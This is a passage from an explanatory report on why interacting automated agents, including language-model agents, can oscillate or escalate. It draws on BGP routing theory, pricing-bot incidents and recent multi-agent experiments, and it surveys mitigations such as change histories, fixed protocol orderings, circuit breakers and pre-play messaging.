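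The arbitrated system typically came to rest with 26 blocks for the call phone, 18 for the download phone, and a cap of 44. Because the two quotas added up to the cap, the latency agent couldn't raise a quota and the energy agent couldn't lower the cap. The arbiter had brought the system to a standstill, but the agents still had opposing aims.

This protected the download phone, but the call phone missed its delay target more often than in any other arrangement. The simulated radio had noisy delays, so the absolute failure rates mean little. When Hashemi Natanzi and Tang removed the agents and fixed the quotas and cap at these settings, the call phone missed its target 87.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% under arbitration. They could not fully explain the difference. They suggest letting an agent propose a higher quota and a higher cap together, which the current arbiter doesn't support.

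### Must the two controllers cycle?

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also sketch a proof that two such agents, acting directly on delayed information, enter a limit cycle, a repeating pattern that doesn't die out. In their model, the latency agent responds to a lower cap by raising the quota, and the energy agent responds to a larger quota by lowering the cap. Because both responses are decreasing, their combination is increasing, so a fall in the cap leads to a further fall.

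Suppose each agent overreacts by a factor of 1.5 and they take turns, each acting on current information. If the cap starts 2 blocks below its balance point, the latency agent sets the quota 3 blocks above its own balance point. The energy agent then moves the cap to 4.5 below, and the latency agent moves the quota to 6.75 above. The cap keeps falling, without swinging back, until it reaches a limit and the system stops with a high quota and a low cap. If the cap starts above its balance point, the system stops with a low quota and a high cap.

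The two corners are like the two stable states of DISAGREE, and timing matters in the same way. If both agents act simultaneously on old information, and the quota and the cap both start 2 blocks above balance, each agent responds to the other's high value. Both values then move to 3 below balance, then to 4.5 above, and so on. But if the cap starts 2 below and the quota 2 above, the system heads for a corner even when the agents act simultaneously. In this model, a cycle therefore needs delayed information or simultaneous moves, and even then it depends on the starting point.

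The proof sketch does include delay. An agent keeps moving in the same direction until it can see the effect of its earlier steps, so it overshoots. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang then argue that a system with finitely many states must eventually repeat itself, and that it can't come to rest because its balance point is unstable. The last step doesn't follow, because the system could come to rest in a corner instead. They leave the complete argument to a later version.

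### Late corrections among language models

Delay can cause overshooting even among agents that share an aim. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied language models that discuss a question while a verifier corrects what they said some rounds earlier. In the simplest version of Itkin's model, the error changes as follows:

*e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) − *α* · *e*(*t* − *ℓ*),

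where *α* is the strength of the correction and *ℓ* is the delay in rounds. The error dies out only if *α* is greater than zero and less than 2 sin(π / (4*ℓ* + 2)).

| Delay in rounds | Correction strength must be below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.618 |
| 5 | 0.285 |

Suppose an estimate starts 8 too high and *α* is 0.5. Without delay, the error falls to 4, then 2, then 1. With a delay of five rounds, the first six corrections all respond to the original error, so each subtracts 4 and the estimate ends up 16 too low. It reaches 18 too low before it turns back, and later swings are larger.

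Itkin tested this with six language models and eight questions with numerical answers. Three agents discussed each question, while a separate program calculated the delayed correction and passed it to them. With *α* = 0.5 and a delay of five rounds, the estimates went both above and below the right answer in at least 96% of runs for five of the models, and in 58% for Mistral-Nemo. With no delay, this happened in at most 4% of runs for any model.

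This shows that language models can carry a delayed correction through a discussion and overshoot as a result. But the prompts told the agents to follow the suggested corrections, so the experiment supplied the rule that caused the overshoot. Language models that check facts in the ordinary way may not follow such a rule. Each run lasted only 22 rounds, and Itkin does not claim that the swings would have continued.

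A larger test used 400 factual questions and a language model as the verifier. Three agents exchanged answers with four others that always answered incorrectly, and the verifier responded either immediately or five rounds late. The results don't show whether the delay made the agents' errors more or less variable, mainly because the agents often declined to answer.

### Many agents answering one signal

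A choice that makes sense for one agent can cause large swings if thousands make it at once. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which many consumers use AI agents to find the cheapest insurance or energy provider. One provider lowers its price slightly, and a large number of agents switch to it. The provider responds to the surge in demand by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next provider, which does the same.

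The size of the swing depends on how many agents switch at once. Suppose 1,000 buyer agents choose between providers A and B, and each provider charges $50 plus $1 for every 100 customers. All the agents start with A, so A charges $60 and B charges $50. If they all switch at once, the prices swap and the agents all switch back. If only a tenth of the more expensive provider's customers switch in each round, A has 478 customers and B has 522 after seven rounds. From then on, about 50 customers move back and forth, and each price changes by about 50 cents instead of $10.

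If many operators rely on the same few language models, their agents might look independent but respond to a price change in nearly the same way, which could make large swings more likely. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* raises this concern in connection with the 2010 flash crash, when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in US share prices, though that was a cascade rather than a cycle. Reid and colleagues' scenario is plausible but hypothetical. It assumes that providers raise their prices soon after demand rises and that switching costs little.

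### Rules that multiply each other

The best-known case of separately run programs driving each other to absurd behaviour involves a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. In April 2011, two sellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for new copies. The biologist Michael Eisen followed the prices and described them in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). The pattern suggested that both sellers used automatic rules:

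- profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's price.
- bordeebook set its price at about 1.2706 times profnath's price.

Each rule can make sense on its own. Profnath would appear first when customers sorted by price because it charged slightly less than its competitor. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract buyers. If someone ordered the book from bordeebook, it could buy profnath's copy and keep the difference.

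The trouble comes from the product of the two multipliers. If profnath starts at price *p*, its price after *n* full rounds is

*p* · (0.9983 × 1.2706)ⁿ ≈ *p* · 1.268ⁿ.

Each round therefore raises both prices by about 27%. At that rate, profnath's price would take about 51 rounds to rise from $106 to the $18.7 million it reached on 18 April, when bordeebook was asking $23.7 million. The next day, profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed. Soon afterwards, bordeebook's program cut its price to $134.97, again about 1.2706 times profnath's.

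This was runaway escalation, which lasted until someone apparently stepped in. Whether the prices rise or fall depends only on the product of the two multipliers. If profnath had charged 0.75 times bordeebook's price, the product would have been about 0.95 and both prices would have fallen towards zero. Either process would become an endless cycle if one seller's program automatically returned to a normal price whenever it reached a set limit.

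## Which routing guarantees still hold when the participants are AI agents?

The simulated markets and controllers differ from BGP in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which differences matter. One way to separate their effects is to replace the networks in the three-node BAD GADGET with purchasing agents and change one assumption at a time.

### Three buyers and a data feed

Three companies each have an agent that needs a market-data feed every day. An agent can buy the feed from its source for $100 a day. The source lets each direct buyer share the feed with one other company, which pays the source $60 instead of $100. Agent 1 can share only with agent 3, agent 2 only with agent 1, and agent 3 only with agent 2. An agent that receives a shared feed cannot pass it on. A company loses $140 in business for each day without the feed.

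For agent 1, buying directly corresponds to the path (1 0), and sharing corresponds to (1 2 0). The licence rules out longer paths. Each agent ranks sharing first and buying directly second, so the ring contains the same dispute wheel as BAD GADGET and has no stable state.

Every evening, each agent sees what the others are doing and picks its cheapest option for the next day, assuming that they won't change:

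| Day | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | shares | direct | direct | 2 sees that 3 is direct and shares |
| 2 | no feed | shares | direct | 1 has lost its supply and goes direct |
| 3 | direct | shares | direct | 3 sees that 1 is direct and shares |
| 4 | direct | no feed | shares | 2 has lost its supply and goes direct |
| 5 | direct | direct | shares | 1 sees that 2 is direct and shares |
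| 6 | shares | direct | no feed | 3 has lost its supply and goes direct |

Day 7 is the same as day 1. In each six-day round, an agent buys directly for three days, shares for two and has no feed for one, at an average cost of (3 × 100 + 2 × 60 + 140) / 6 = $93.33 a day. This is less than the $100 a day it would pay by always buying directly, so the agents have little reason to stop.

### Contracts and cancellation fees

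A minimum contract term slows the cycle. Suppose a direct purchase lasts at least *T* days. An agent that wants to share must wait until its term ends, then switches as before. A round takes 3(*T* + 1)/2 days on average, so a 30-day term lengthens a round from six days to 46.5. The average cost falls to about $87.50 a day because agents lose their supply less often.

A cancellation fee can end the cycle. An agent that looks only one day ahead never leaves a direct contract if the fee is more than the $40 it would save the next day. An agent without a feed still buys directly, so each agent changes at most once and the ring settles regardless of timing. The ring then has four stable states, one with all three agents buying directly and three with a single agent sharing. With the fee, the theorem of Jaggard and colleagues on groups with two stable states does not apply to these agents.

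The fee has to match how far ahead the agents look. An agent that expects the saving to last 30 days would pay up to $1,200 to switch. A fee on every change, including new purchases, could also leave a company without a feed if its agent thinks buying one costs too much.

### Memory of past rounds

Memory can slow the cycle without ending it. Suppose each agent counts the days on which its neighbour has bought directly, and shares if they make up more than half of all days so far. Game theorists call this rule fictitious play, and Hart and Mas-Colell list it among the rules that can fail to reach an equilibrium.

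In the feed ring, each pause between changes lasts about as long as the previous two combined. Each agent's tally is its number of direct days minus its number of other days, and an agent changes its choice when its neighbour's tally crosses zero. After a crossing, the tally moves away from zero for two pauses, then takes a third to return. Pauses of 5 and 8 days are therefore followed by pauses of about 13, 21 and 34 days. An agent can go without a feed for an entire pause because its long-run count still favours sharing.

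An agent could instead remember what happened after it last switched. Sharing saved it $40 on each of two days, then cost it an extra $40 on the day it had no feed, so switching still saved money overall. If a day without the feed cost more than $180, the agent would save money by always buying directly. A single agent that did so would end the cycle. For example, if agent 2 always buys directly, agent 1 shares and agent 3 buys directly. But when a day without the feed costs $140, agent 2 would pay $100 a day instead of an average of $93.33, while agent 1's cost would fall to $60. Each agent would therefore prefer that another one stop switching.

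### Random choice

Random timing doesn't help here, because the ring has no stable state to reach. *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira, 2011) gives an example where it does help. Three networks each prefer the path through both neighbours to their direct link, and the direct link to the path through one neighbour. They can cycle forever, but they also have one stable state, in which all three use their direct links. If each network always has some chance of moving next, they reach that state with probability 1. Fabrikant and colleagues prove that the same is true of any game that has exactly one stable state and keeps exactly one whichever options are removed.

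The agents could also choose at random what to buy. If each tosses a coin every day, sharing and buying directly both cost $100 on average, so no agent gains by changing its odds. This is a Nash equilibrium, but each agent still changes its purchase on about half of all days.

The equilibrium is also fragile. If agent 2 buys directly 60% of the time, sharing costs agent 1 only $92 on average, so agent 1 should always share. Language models may not randomise accurately enough to avoid this. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) cites two studies in which models playing rock-paper-scissors favoured some moves over others. Learning doesn't necessarily lead to the right odds either. In *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier*, Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues studied a ring with the same best responses, in which players gradually shift towards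 whichever action has the higher payoff. Except from special starting points, play approaches the six-state cycle, not the equilibrium. Like the three buyers, the players do better in the cycle than at the equilibrium.

A shared random draw works better. Each day it picks one agent to share and tells the other two to buy directly. The agents still switch from day to day, but the switching does no harm because nobody loses the feed, and the average cost falls to $86.67. An agent told to buy directly doesn't know which of the others is sharing, so sharing would cost it (60 + 140) / 2 = $100 on average, and it would gain nothing by disobeying. But if the agents can see who was picked, one of the two told to buy directly will know that its neighbour is also buying directly and will want to share.

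### Side payments

Agent 1 could pay agent 2 to keep buying directly. A daily payment without a contract barely works, because agent 2 would save $40 by sharing and agent 1 has only $40 to offer. A binding contract works better, because the agents can split what they save by avoiding the cycle. If agent 1 pays each of the others $13.33 a day and agent 2 promises to keep buying directly, each agent pays a net $86.67 a day. Agent 2 could still save $26.67 a day by breaking its promise, so someone has to enforce the contract.

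Suppose the $60 goes to the agent that shares its feed instead of to the source. A direct buyer with a partner then pays a net $40, so it has no reason to leave. The ring has three stable states, each with one agent sharing, and it settles if the agents move one at a time. If all three start by buying directly and always move together, they all try to share, find that nobody has a feed, and go back to buying directly, and the cycle repeats. Payments from customers have a similar effect in routing.

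### Do language-model agents have fixed rankings?

The feed agents follow rules as rigid as a router's. A program that always buys the cheapest offer and always breaks ties the same way has the fixed ranking that Griffin and colleagues' model requires.

A language model's ranking may depend on the wording of the question. In repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that switching the prompts from English to Vietnamese often reversed the agents' behaviour. Models that did relatively well in one language tended to do badly in the other. In one Vietnamese version, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to misread the size of the penalties and maximised them. An operator who looks for a dispute wheel in the agents' stated preferences may therefore be checking rankings that the agents won't follow.

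Agents may also have good reason not to choose their best response to the others' current choices. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) studied a game about sharing network resources and another about competing producers. When the prompts covered several rounds and the players' interests weren't directly opposed, the agents tended to cooperate instead of converging to a Nash equilibrium. Three cooperative feed buyers might take turns sharing, at the same average cost as the random draw.

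*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves more generally that agents that learn to predict one another and eventually respond well to their predictions come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The proof assumes that every agent sees every move, that there are finitely many agents and actions, and that each agent's initial beliefs give some weight to how the others really behave. The proof does not cover a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors.

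The feed ring is outside that excluded class because an agent can always buy directly for $100, so the others can't force it to pay more. But an equilibrium of a repeated game is a set of plans for all future rounds, and those plans can have the agents take turns forever. Kang's theorem therefore allows endless switching, even though it rules out switching that an agent could profitably avoid.

### Options, protocols and membership

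Unlike routers, agents that set prices can have endless options, which makes runaway escalation possible. But letting agents split a purchase can also create a stable state, as splitting traffic does in the fractional stable paths problem. *Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems* (2009) describes that problem as a game in which networks divide their traffic among several paths, within the capacity provided by networks further along each path.

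Suppose the three agents each need 1,000 survey responses, and any 1,000 will do. Each can buy 500 directly and copy the 500 that its neighbour bought, for a total of $80. The agents still have to find this split. If all three buy 600 directly, each then needs to buy only 400, and once they all cut back to 400, each needs to buy 600 again. If each agent moves only halfway towards its target, their purchases settle at 500 each. Splitting wouldn't work for a feed with two distinct halves, because neighbours would have to buy opposite halves, which is impossible in a ring of three.

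Agents can share a message format, as networks do in BGP, and still interpret the messages differently. For example, one agent might treat a quoted price as a reservation while another treats it as an estimate. *DICE* (2026) argues that a group of language-model agents can become unstable when the agents mix conventions, even if each convention is reasonable. It proposes a mechanism that steers the group towards a single convention. Simple messages may also help. In the experiments by Lorè and colleagues, non-binding messages reduced switching and also raised the share of rounds in which both players chose A by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game.

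Messages can also get lost or contain errors. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) compare a language model to an unreliable link in a control system. Slow answers act as delays, failed calls as lost messages, and hallucinations (plausible but false outputs) as corrupted measurements. The theorem on dispute wheels allows for delays, but not for lost messages or for false messages that keep arriving indefinitely. If agent 1 never learns that agent 2 has stopped buying directly, it may keep planning around a feed it no longer has.

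A new participant can also make a stable system oscillate. The theorem covers link failures, which only remove options, but a new participant adds them. Suppose only agents 1 and 2 exist. Agent 2 has to buy directly, agent 1 shares, and the pair is stable. When agent 3 joins, it offers agent 2 a feed to share and wants to share agent 1's feed. This completes the ring, which starts to cycle even though agents 1 and 2 have not changed their preferences.

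### A guarantee that depends on consistent choices

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured how closely language models follow a ranking. Six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, sorted themselves into teams to answer questions. A team's value rose with the range of its members' skills and fell with its size, and each agent aimed for the highest value per member. One agent could move in each round, and the agents had 30 rounds to reach a division that none of them preferred to leave.

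Such a division doesn't always exist. In one of their examples, a strong agent gets 0.85 alone and a weak agent gets 0.25, but as a team they get about 0.32 each. The weak agent joins the strong one, the strong one leaves, and the weak one wants to join again.

Guo and colleagues prove that the agents reach a stable division if several conditions hold. One is that every move that benefits the agent making it also raises the total value of all the teams. Another concerns how well agents can tell options apart:

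*ε* < *δ*/2

Here *δ* is the smallest difference between two unequal values, about 0.08 in the experiment, and *ε* is the difference in value below which an agent's choices become nearly random. The guarantee requires *ε* to be below about 0.04, but the rough estimates were 0.14 for Claude 3, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3. Guo and colleagues set *ε* at the difference in value where agents no longer choose the worse team more than half the time, although in their own model the worse team is never the more likely choice.

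Because the models fail this condition, Guo and colleagues offer a probabilistic guarantee instead:

Pr(stable) ≥ *p*^*K* · *q*^*E* · *γ*

An agent gives the same answer to a repeated question with probability *p* for each of the *K* close decisions and *q* for each of the *E* easy ones. Consistent agents reach a stable division with probability *γ*. With the reported values, the bound *p*ᴷ × *q*ᴱ × *γ* is 0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.35. The agents reached stability in 73.2% of episodes when a structured prompt took them through each team's skills and costs.

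This guarantee is weak. It assumes that inconsistencies occur independently, although the same confusing question could easily mislead several agents. The value of 0.90 for *γ* also comes from the experiment. With the theoretical minimum of about 0.38, the bound falls to roughly 0.15, which is lower than the 28.3% rate at which assigning agents to teams at random produced a stable division.

In the experiments, replacing a standard prompt with the structured one raised consistency from 0.64 to 0.86 and stability from 41.8% to 73.2%. In one unstable episode under the standard prompt, an agent repeatedly joined and left the same team. Guo and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than choosing well, but the two rose together so closely that the experiment can't separate their effects. Consistency also helps only if a stable state exists, since the feed agents are perfectly consistent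 and never settle.

Stability fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten. All the models date from 2024, so current models may be considerably more consistent.

### Agreement that dissolves

Agents can also reach agreement and then abandon it. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer a maths question with 17, 17 and 13. After they read one another's reasoning, one changes its answer from 17 to 13, making 13 the majority answer. In tests on general-knowledge questions, a small Llama model changed 64 of its 100 answers after seeing those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, while DeepSeek-R1 changed only one.

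Aegean, a protocol from Ruan and colleagues, accepts an answer only if enough agents give it for several consecutive rounds. The researchers prove that the process ends and that later answers are never worse than earlier ones. The proof assumes a fixed group in which fewer than half the agents fail, and a single measure of quality for everyone's answers. It also assumes that an agent shown several answers always produces one at least as good as the best of them.

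The paper's results contradict this last assumption. On 90 difficult competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 was right 70% of the time, but the Llama model was right only 54.4% of the time after seeing DeepSeek-R1's answers. So on at least about 14 problems, the Llama model must have seen a correct answer and still given a wrong one.

Separate operators usually don't share a measure of quality, because a lower price helps the buyer at the seller's expense. Waiting for an agent to repeat its choice can also mislead an observer. Each feed agent buys directly for three days in a row, so someone who watched one agent and required two unchanged days would wrongly conclude that it had settled.

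### Is there a hierarchy among agents?

The Gao-Rexford conditions require a hierarchy without loops, which is realistic for the internet because small networks buy from larger ones. Nobody seems to have mapped comparable relationships among deployed AI agents, and we have less reason to expect a hierarchy there. A translation agent might buy searches from a research agent that buys translations from it. The feed agents form a similar loop, because each depends on the next.

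Routing guarantees look more likely to hold when agents delegate parts of a task to other agents, which may delegate further. Operators can forbid loops, so that no task returns to an agent that has already delegated it. This prevents agents from waiting for their own work. If each agent's choices also depend only on those of the agents below it, the lowest agents settle on their choices first, then the agents that rely on them, and so on, whatever the timing.

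But agents can affect one another without delegating tasks. The feed agents give each other no tasks, so their delegation graph has no loops, yet they cycle forever. Two agents working for the same manager can also compete for the same servers or budget. To guarantee stability this way, operators would have to rule out loops in who responds to whose choices, which a record of delegated tasks doesn't show. And if an agent at the bottom keeps changing its answer, the agents above it have to keep responding.

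Engineers use another kind of hierarchy inside a single system. Du and Chan recommend that a language model update goals every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller keeps the equipment stable between those updates. If the controller can tolerate disturbances and the model's errors are bounded, the system should stay near its target, within a margin that grows with the errors and the time between updates. They present this as a design template, not a theorem, and call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

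### Which guarantees carry over?

The routing results are mathematical, so they apply to any agents that meet their conditions. The last column of the table describes language-model agents with separate operators, which often don't meet those conditions.

| Guarantee | Condition | For AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| There is one stable state, and the system reaches it whatever the timing | No dispute wheel, fixed rankings and best responses | Weakened, because inconsistent agents can keep switching even without a wheel |
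| The system stays safe when links fail | No dispute wheel before the failure | Weakened, because it covers departures but not new agents |
| Temporary false announcements only delay settling | No dispute wheel, and announcements eventually become accurate | Weakened, because agents may never stop making errors |
| Random timing ends a cycle with probability 1 | The agents can reach a stable state from every state | Intact for reaching a stable state, but inconsistent agents may leave it again |
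| Operators can ensure stability by following simple rules of their own | The Gao-Rexford conditions, including a hierarchy without loops | Not at all, unless the agents' market has such a hierarchy |
| The system settles within a few phases | A short hierarchy and the matching preferences | Not at all, for the same reason |

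## What could agent protocols and marketplaces do to prevent or contain cycling?

AI agents with separate operators often don't meet the conditions that keep routing stable, so the people who run marketplaces or write protocols may have to deal with cycles directly. They have roughly four options:

| Approach | What it needs to know | Who must adopt it | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect disputes as they happen | What caused each change | Everyone in the ring, or a marketplace that records all their trades | Agents may lose an option over a dispute that would have ended by itself |
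| Limit the pace | How often agents switch | The marketplace | Agents with good reasons to switch have to wait |
| Let agents exchange messages first | Only what the agents choose to reveal | The agents concerned | Rival sellers may settle on high prices |
| Fix a rule in the protocol | Nothing private | Nearly everyone | Operators may not get the option they prefer |

### Recording the cause of each change

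Flap damping can't tell a policy dispute from a faulty cable, because it only counts changes. In 2000, Griffin and Wilfong proposed a version of BGP in which every message also carries a history of the changes that led to it. It works roughly like this:

1. A node that moves to a route it ranks higher records that it gained the new route. A node that has to fall back to a lower one records that it lost the old route.
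2. The node adds this record to the history it received with the message that made it change. It sends the longer history to its neighbours along with its new route.
3. If the same route appears twice in a history, the changes have gone round in a circle, and the node stops using that route.

In the three-node BAD GADGET, the history grows like this:

| Step | Change | Record added to the history |
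|---|---|---|
| 1 | Node 2 switches to the route through 3 | gained (2 3 0) |
| 2 | Node 1 loses the route through 2 | lost (1 2 0) |
| 3 | Node 3 switches to the route through 1 | gained (3 1 0) |
| 4 | Node 2 loses the route through 3 | lost (2 3 0) |

At step 4, node 2 finds (2 3 0) in the history twice. The effects of its own switch have travelled around the ring and made that route unavailable, so node 2 permanently rejects (2 3 0) and uses its direct link. Node 1 can then route through node 2, node 3 uses its own direct link, and the routes stop changing.

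The histories reveal route preferences that operators try to keep secret. For example, "gained (2 3 0)" means that node 2 ranks this route above the one it had before. The method can also ban a route unnecessarily. When networks A and B switched at the same moment, their histories would have formed a circle after one round, even though a slight difference in timing would have ended the dispute.

Ee and colleagues later replaced the history with a single number, called a precedence value. Cittadini and colleagues say a metric of this kind can neutralise only the dispute wheels that are actually causing permanent oscillations. In a simplified version, each announcement carries a number that starts at 0, and a node adds 1 if it has fallen back from a route it ranks higher. Nodes choose the route with the lowest number and use their own rankings only to break ties. In BAD GADGET, node 1 falls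 back to its direct link at step 2 and announces it with a 1. Node 3 normally prefers the route through node 1, but its own direct link has a 0, so it keeps that link and the cycle stops.

This number indicates to the neighbours that node 1 once had a better route, but not which one. However, a node also falls back to a worse route when a cable breaks, so in this simple form the neighbours would avoid good backup routes until the node cleared the old one from its memory. Neither scheme seems to have come into use on real networks.

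AI agents could attach similar histories to their offers, but this only works if each agent correctly reports why it changed. A language model's account of its own decision isn't reliable enough for that, and an operator might want to hide the reason.

A marketplace could instead look for cycling in its own transaction records, without knowing the companies' rankings. In the ring of three companies that share a data feed, the records would show on day 7 that all three had returned to their day 1 arrangement, although no price had changed. This repetition wouldn't prove that the cycle is endless, since NAUGHTY GADGET can repeat itself many times and then stop, but it would be a good reason to alert the three operators or offer them a binding contract.

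Reid and colleagues propose a shared log in which each organisation signs the records of what its own agents did. They intend it for working out who was responsible after a failure, but it would also allow this kind of check. No single party on the open internet has such a log.

### Giving every router the same order

A protocol can also prevent disputes without having to detect them. In OPERA-based BGP (OBGP), a design by J. J. Garcia-Luna-Aceves, all routers sort routes in the same order, whatever their operators prefer. Shorter AS paths come first, and a comparison of the AS numbers breaks ties. A router then follows two rules:

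- **Import.** It accepts the first valid route it hears for a destination. After that, it accepts a new route only if it comes before the worst route already stored.
- **Export.** It announces the worst route it has stored.

The operator's local preference still determines which stored route the network's own traffic takes. But switching routes no longer changes what the network announces to its neighbours, so it can't set off a chain of further changes.

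Nickel, Rieger and colleagues built the first working version in 2026 and described it in *Making BGP-4 More Efficient and Oscillation-Free*. They modified GoBGP, an open-source router program, and ran it on emulated networks, five times in each configuration. One network was BAD GADGET. Another had 28 nodes and two rings of conflicting preferences, one with six nodes and the other with eight. A third, used for comparison, had 50 nodes and no conflicts.

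| Network | Test | Ordinary BGP | OBGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAD GADGET | Do routes stop changing? | No | Yes |
| European network | Do routes stop changing? | No | Yes |
| European network | Time to clear all withdrawn routes | 29 to 42 seconds | About 3 seconds |
| Network without conflicts | Time to clear all withdrawn routes | 3 to 7 seconds | 3 to 5 seconds |

The times for ordinary BGP on the European network are probably too low. Many runs passed the 60-second limit, and Nickel and colleagues had to repeat them.

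OBGP keeps BGP's message format and reveals nothing new about operators' rankings. Nickel and colleagues also say that it leaves operators in control of their own traffic, but their results suggest that operators can have almost no control. In BAD GADGET, OBGP routers stored about one route per destination, compared with two under ordinary BGP. A router that has accepted its direct route rejects the longer one its operator would prefer, so the operator has only one route available.

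The same thing could happen in an ordinary network. In the first example, B prefers to reach D through A because A pays B. If B heard D's direct route first, OBGP would make it reject the longer route through A, and B would lose that revenue. If B also kept its usual export policy, it couldn't offer the direct route to its peer C, so C would have no route to D. This fits Feamster and colleagues' finding that such a guarantee leaves operators with little more than shortest-path routing.

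OBGP also lets a router announce one route and use another, which ordinary BGP does not allow. Traffic could then take a different path from the one announced to its sender. Nickel and colleagues tested only the exchange of routes, without forwarding traffic, so their experiments can't show whether this causes trouble. Nobody seems to have deployed the design on the live internet.

### Delays and circuit breakers

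Reid and colleagues suggest two controls for when many buyer agents jump from one provider to the next. A marketplace could impose a delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. It could also monitor how many agents switch at once and respond in stages, first limiting the rate of transactions and then pausing them, as stock exchanges do with circuit breakers. They report no tests of either control.

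A delay gives people time to notice a problem and step in, but it doesn't remove a conflict, and it can make the swings larger. In the earlier example, a tenth of the more expensive provider's customers switched in each round, and provider A went from 1,000 customers to 478, close to an even split.

Now suppose that every switch takes effect five rounds after the agent decides on it, and that in each round a tenth of the agents who haven't yet decided to leave do so. A's price doesn't fall during the first five rounds, so agents keep deciding to leave. A drops below 500 customers only after 12 rounds. By then, agents have made 12 rounds of decisions to leave, so A falls to 282 customers before anyone comes back. The delay makes the overshoot about ten times as large, for the same reason that late corrections made the language models in Itkin's experiment overshoot.

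It would be safer to spread the switches out. If a marketplace processed a random tenth of the requests in each round and let the other agents reconsider at the new prices, the agents would respond to current information and would not all move at once. This helps when a stable state exists. A ring like the three feed buyers has no stable state, so any kind of waiting only slows the cycle.

A pause has a different drawback, because it keeps everyone in their current position. On half the days of the feed cycle, one company has no feed. If the marketplace halts trading on day 2, company 1 loses $140 a day until trading resumes, although it could end its shortage by buying directly. The agents' preferences are the same after the pause, so the cycle continues. The arbiter in the O-RAN experiment also stopped the movement without resolving the conflict.

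Circuit breakers can also stop the wrong agents. If an energy supplier goes bankrupt, thousands of agents will rightly leave it on the same day. A circuit breaker that only counts switches would treat this as a dangerous swing and hold them back, much as flap damping suppresses healthy routes after a single failure. But three companies caught in a cycle, each changing supplier a few times a week, would never trigger it in a large marketplace.

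Very fast cycles are also hard to see. Nickel and colleagues checked their routers once a second, but a route could disappear and return between two checks. They detected the oscillation from the age of each stored route, which reset to zero whenever the router reinstalled it. A marketplace could likewise record how long each agent keeps a supplier, as well as taking snapshots of who is buying from whom.

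Who can apply these controls depends on how much governance the agents share. A company that runs all the agents can impose any limit. In a shared marketplace, the operator can set delays and pauses for everyone. On the open internet, each company can only restrict its own agents, for example by capping how many actions they take per hour. Reid and colleagues note that it is hard to know where to set such caps. They also note that no standards body has brought platforms together to agree on a joint halt, and that an operator who triggered one might not have legal protection.

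### Messages before acting

Even without imposed pauses or delays, agents might change their choices less often if they could tell one another what they planned to do. In experiments by Lorè and colleagues, non-binding one-sentence messages greatly reduced how often small language models changed their choices in two-player games. The reduction ranged from 39 percentage points in Stag Hunt, where both players do best by cooperating but cooperating alone is costly, to 52 in Snowdrift. It varied more between models, from 83 points for Qwen 2.5 and 74 for Granite 3.3 to only 15 for Gemma 2 and 8 for Falcon 3.

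Messages significantly increased switching in five cases, all involving Gemma or Falcon in games that the prompt described as social or team situations. The description alone could therefore reverse the effect of messages.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with the messages' content. Lorè and colleagues replayed Qwen's decisions with the earlier rounds held fixed and changed only the latest message. The partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 13 percentage points, and unrelated text lowered it by 7. But presenting unrelated text as if it came from the partner increased switching in all four models.

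An earlier study by two of the same researchers included larger groups. Lorè and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, used the same four models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. To measure instability, they fitted a smooth curve to the average cooperation rate over ten rounds and calculated how far the actual averages were from it. Messages significantly reduced instability in 17 of 24 combinations of model and description.

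They then put 50 agents in a network, where each played against all its neighbours and sent them one shared message per round. The table shows how much messages reduced instability under the neutral description, and negative numbers mean that messages increased it. Asterisks mark significant results, and the network columns are for randomly linked networks.

| Model | Pairs | Network, full sentences | Network, one word |
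|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.317* | 0.000 | −0.024* |
| Granite 3.3 | 0.144* | 0.014* | 0.026 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.066* | 0.000 | −0.011* |
| Falcon 3 | 0.019 | 0.015* | 0.014* |

Qwen's large improvement in pairs disappeared in the network, and one-word messages made both Qwen and Gemma less steady than no messages did. Lorè and Heydari suggest that a single word without context adds noise, so agents may do better to send nothing.

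Their measure may exaggerate the contrast because it averages over the whole group. If, in every round, half the agents switch from A to B and the other half switch from B to A, the average stays constant even though every agent is changing. Such cancellation is more likely among 50 agents than in a pair, and it would leave little measured instability for messages to reduce. The later study avoids the problem by counting each agent's own changes, but it covers only pairs.

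A more basic reason these results tell us little about a ring of operators is that all four games have at least one stable state, while the feed ring has none. In Stag Hunt, for example, neither player wants to change when both cooperate or when both defect. Messages can help two agents find such a state or stay in it. But non-binding messages can't create one in the feed ring, because an agent that has promised to keep buying directly still saves money by breaking its promise as soon as it can share.

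A pair is also simpler because each message reaches the only other agent that matters. In a ring, an agreement between two neighbours can fail because of a third company outside it. Both players in these experiments also ran on the same model, whereas separate operators may use different ones.

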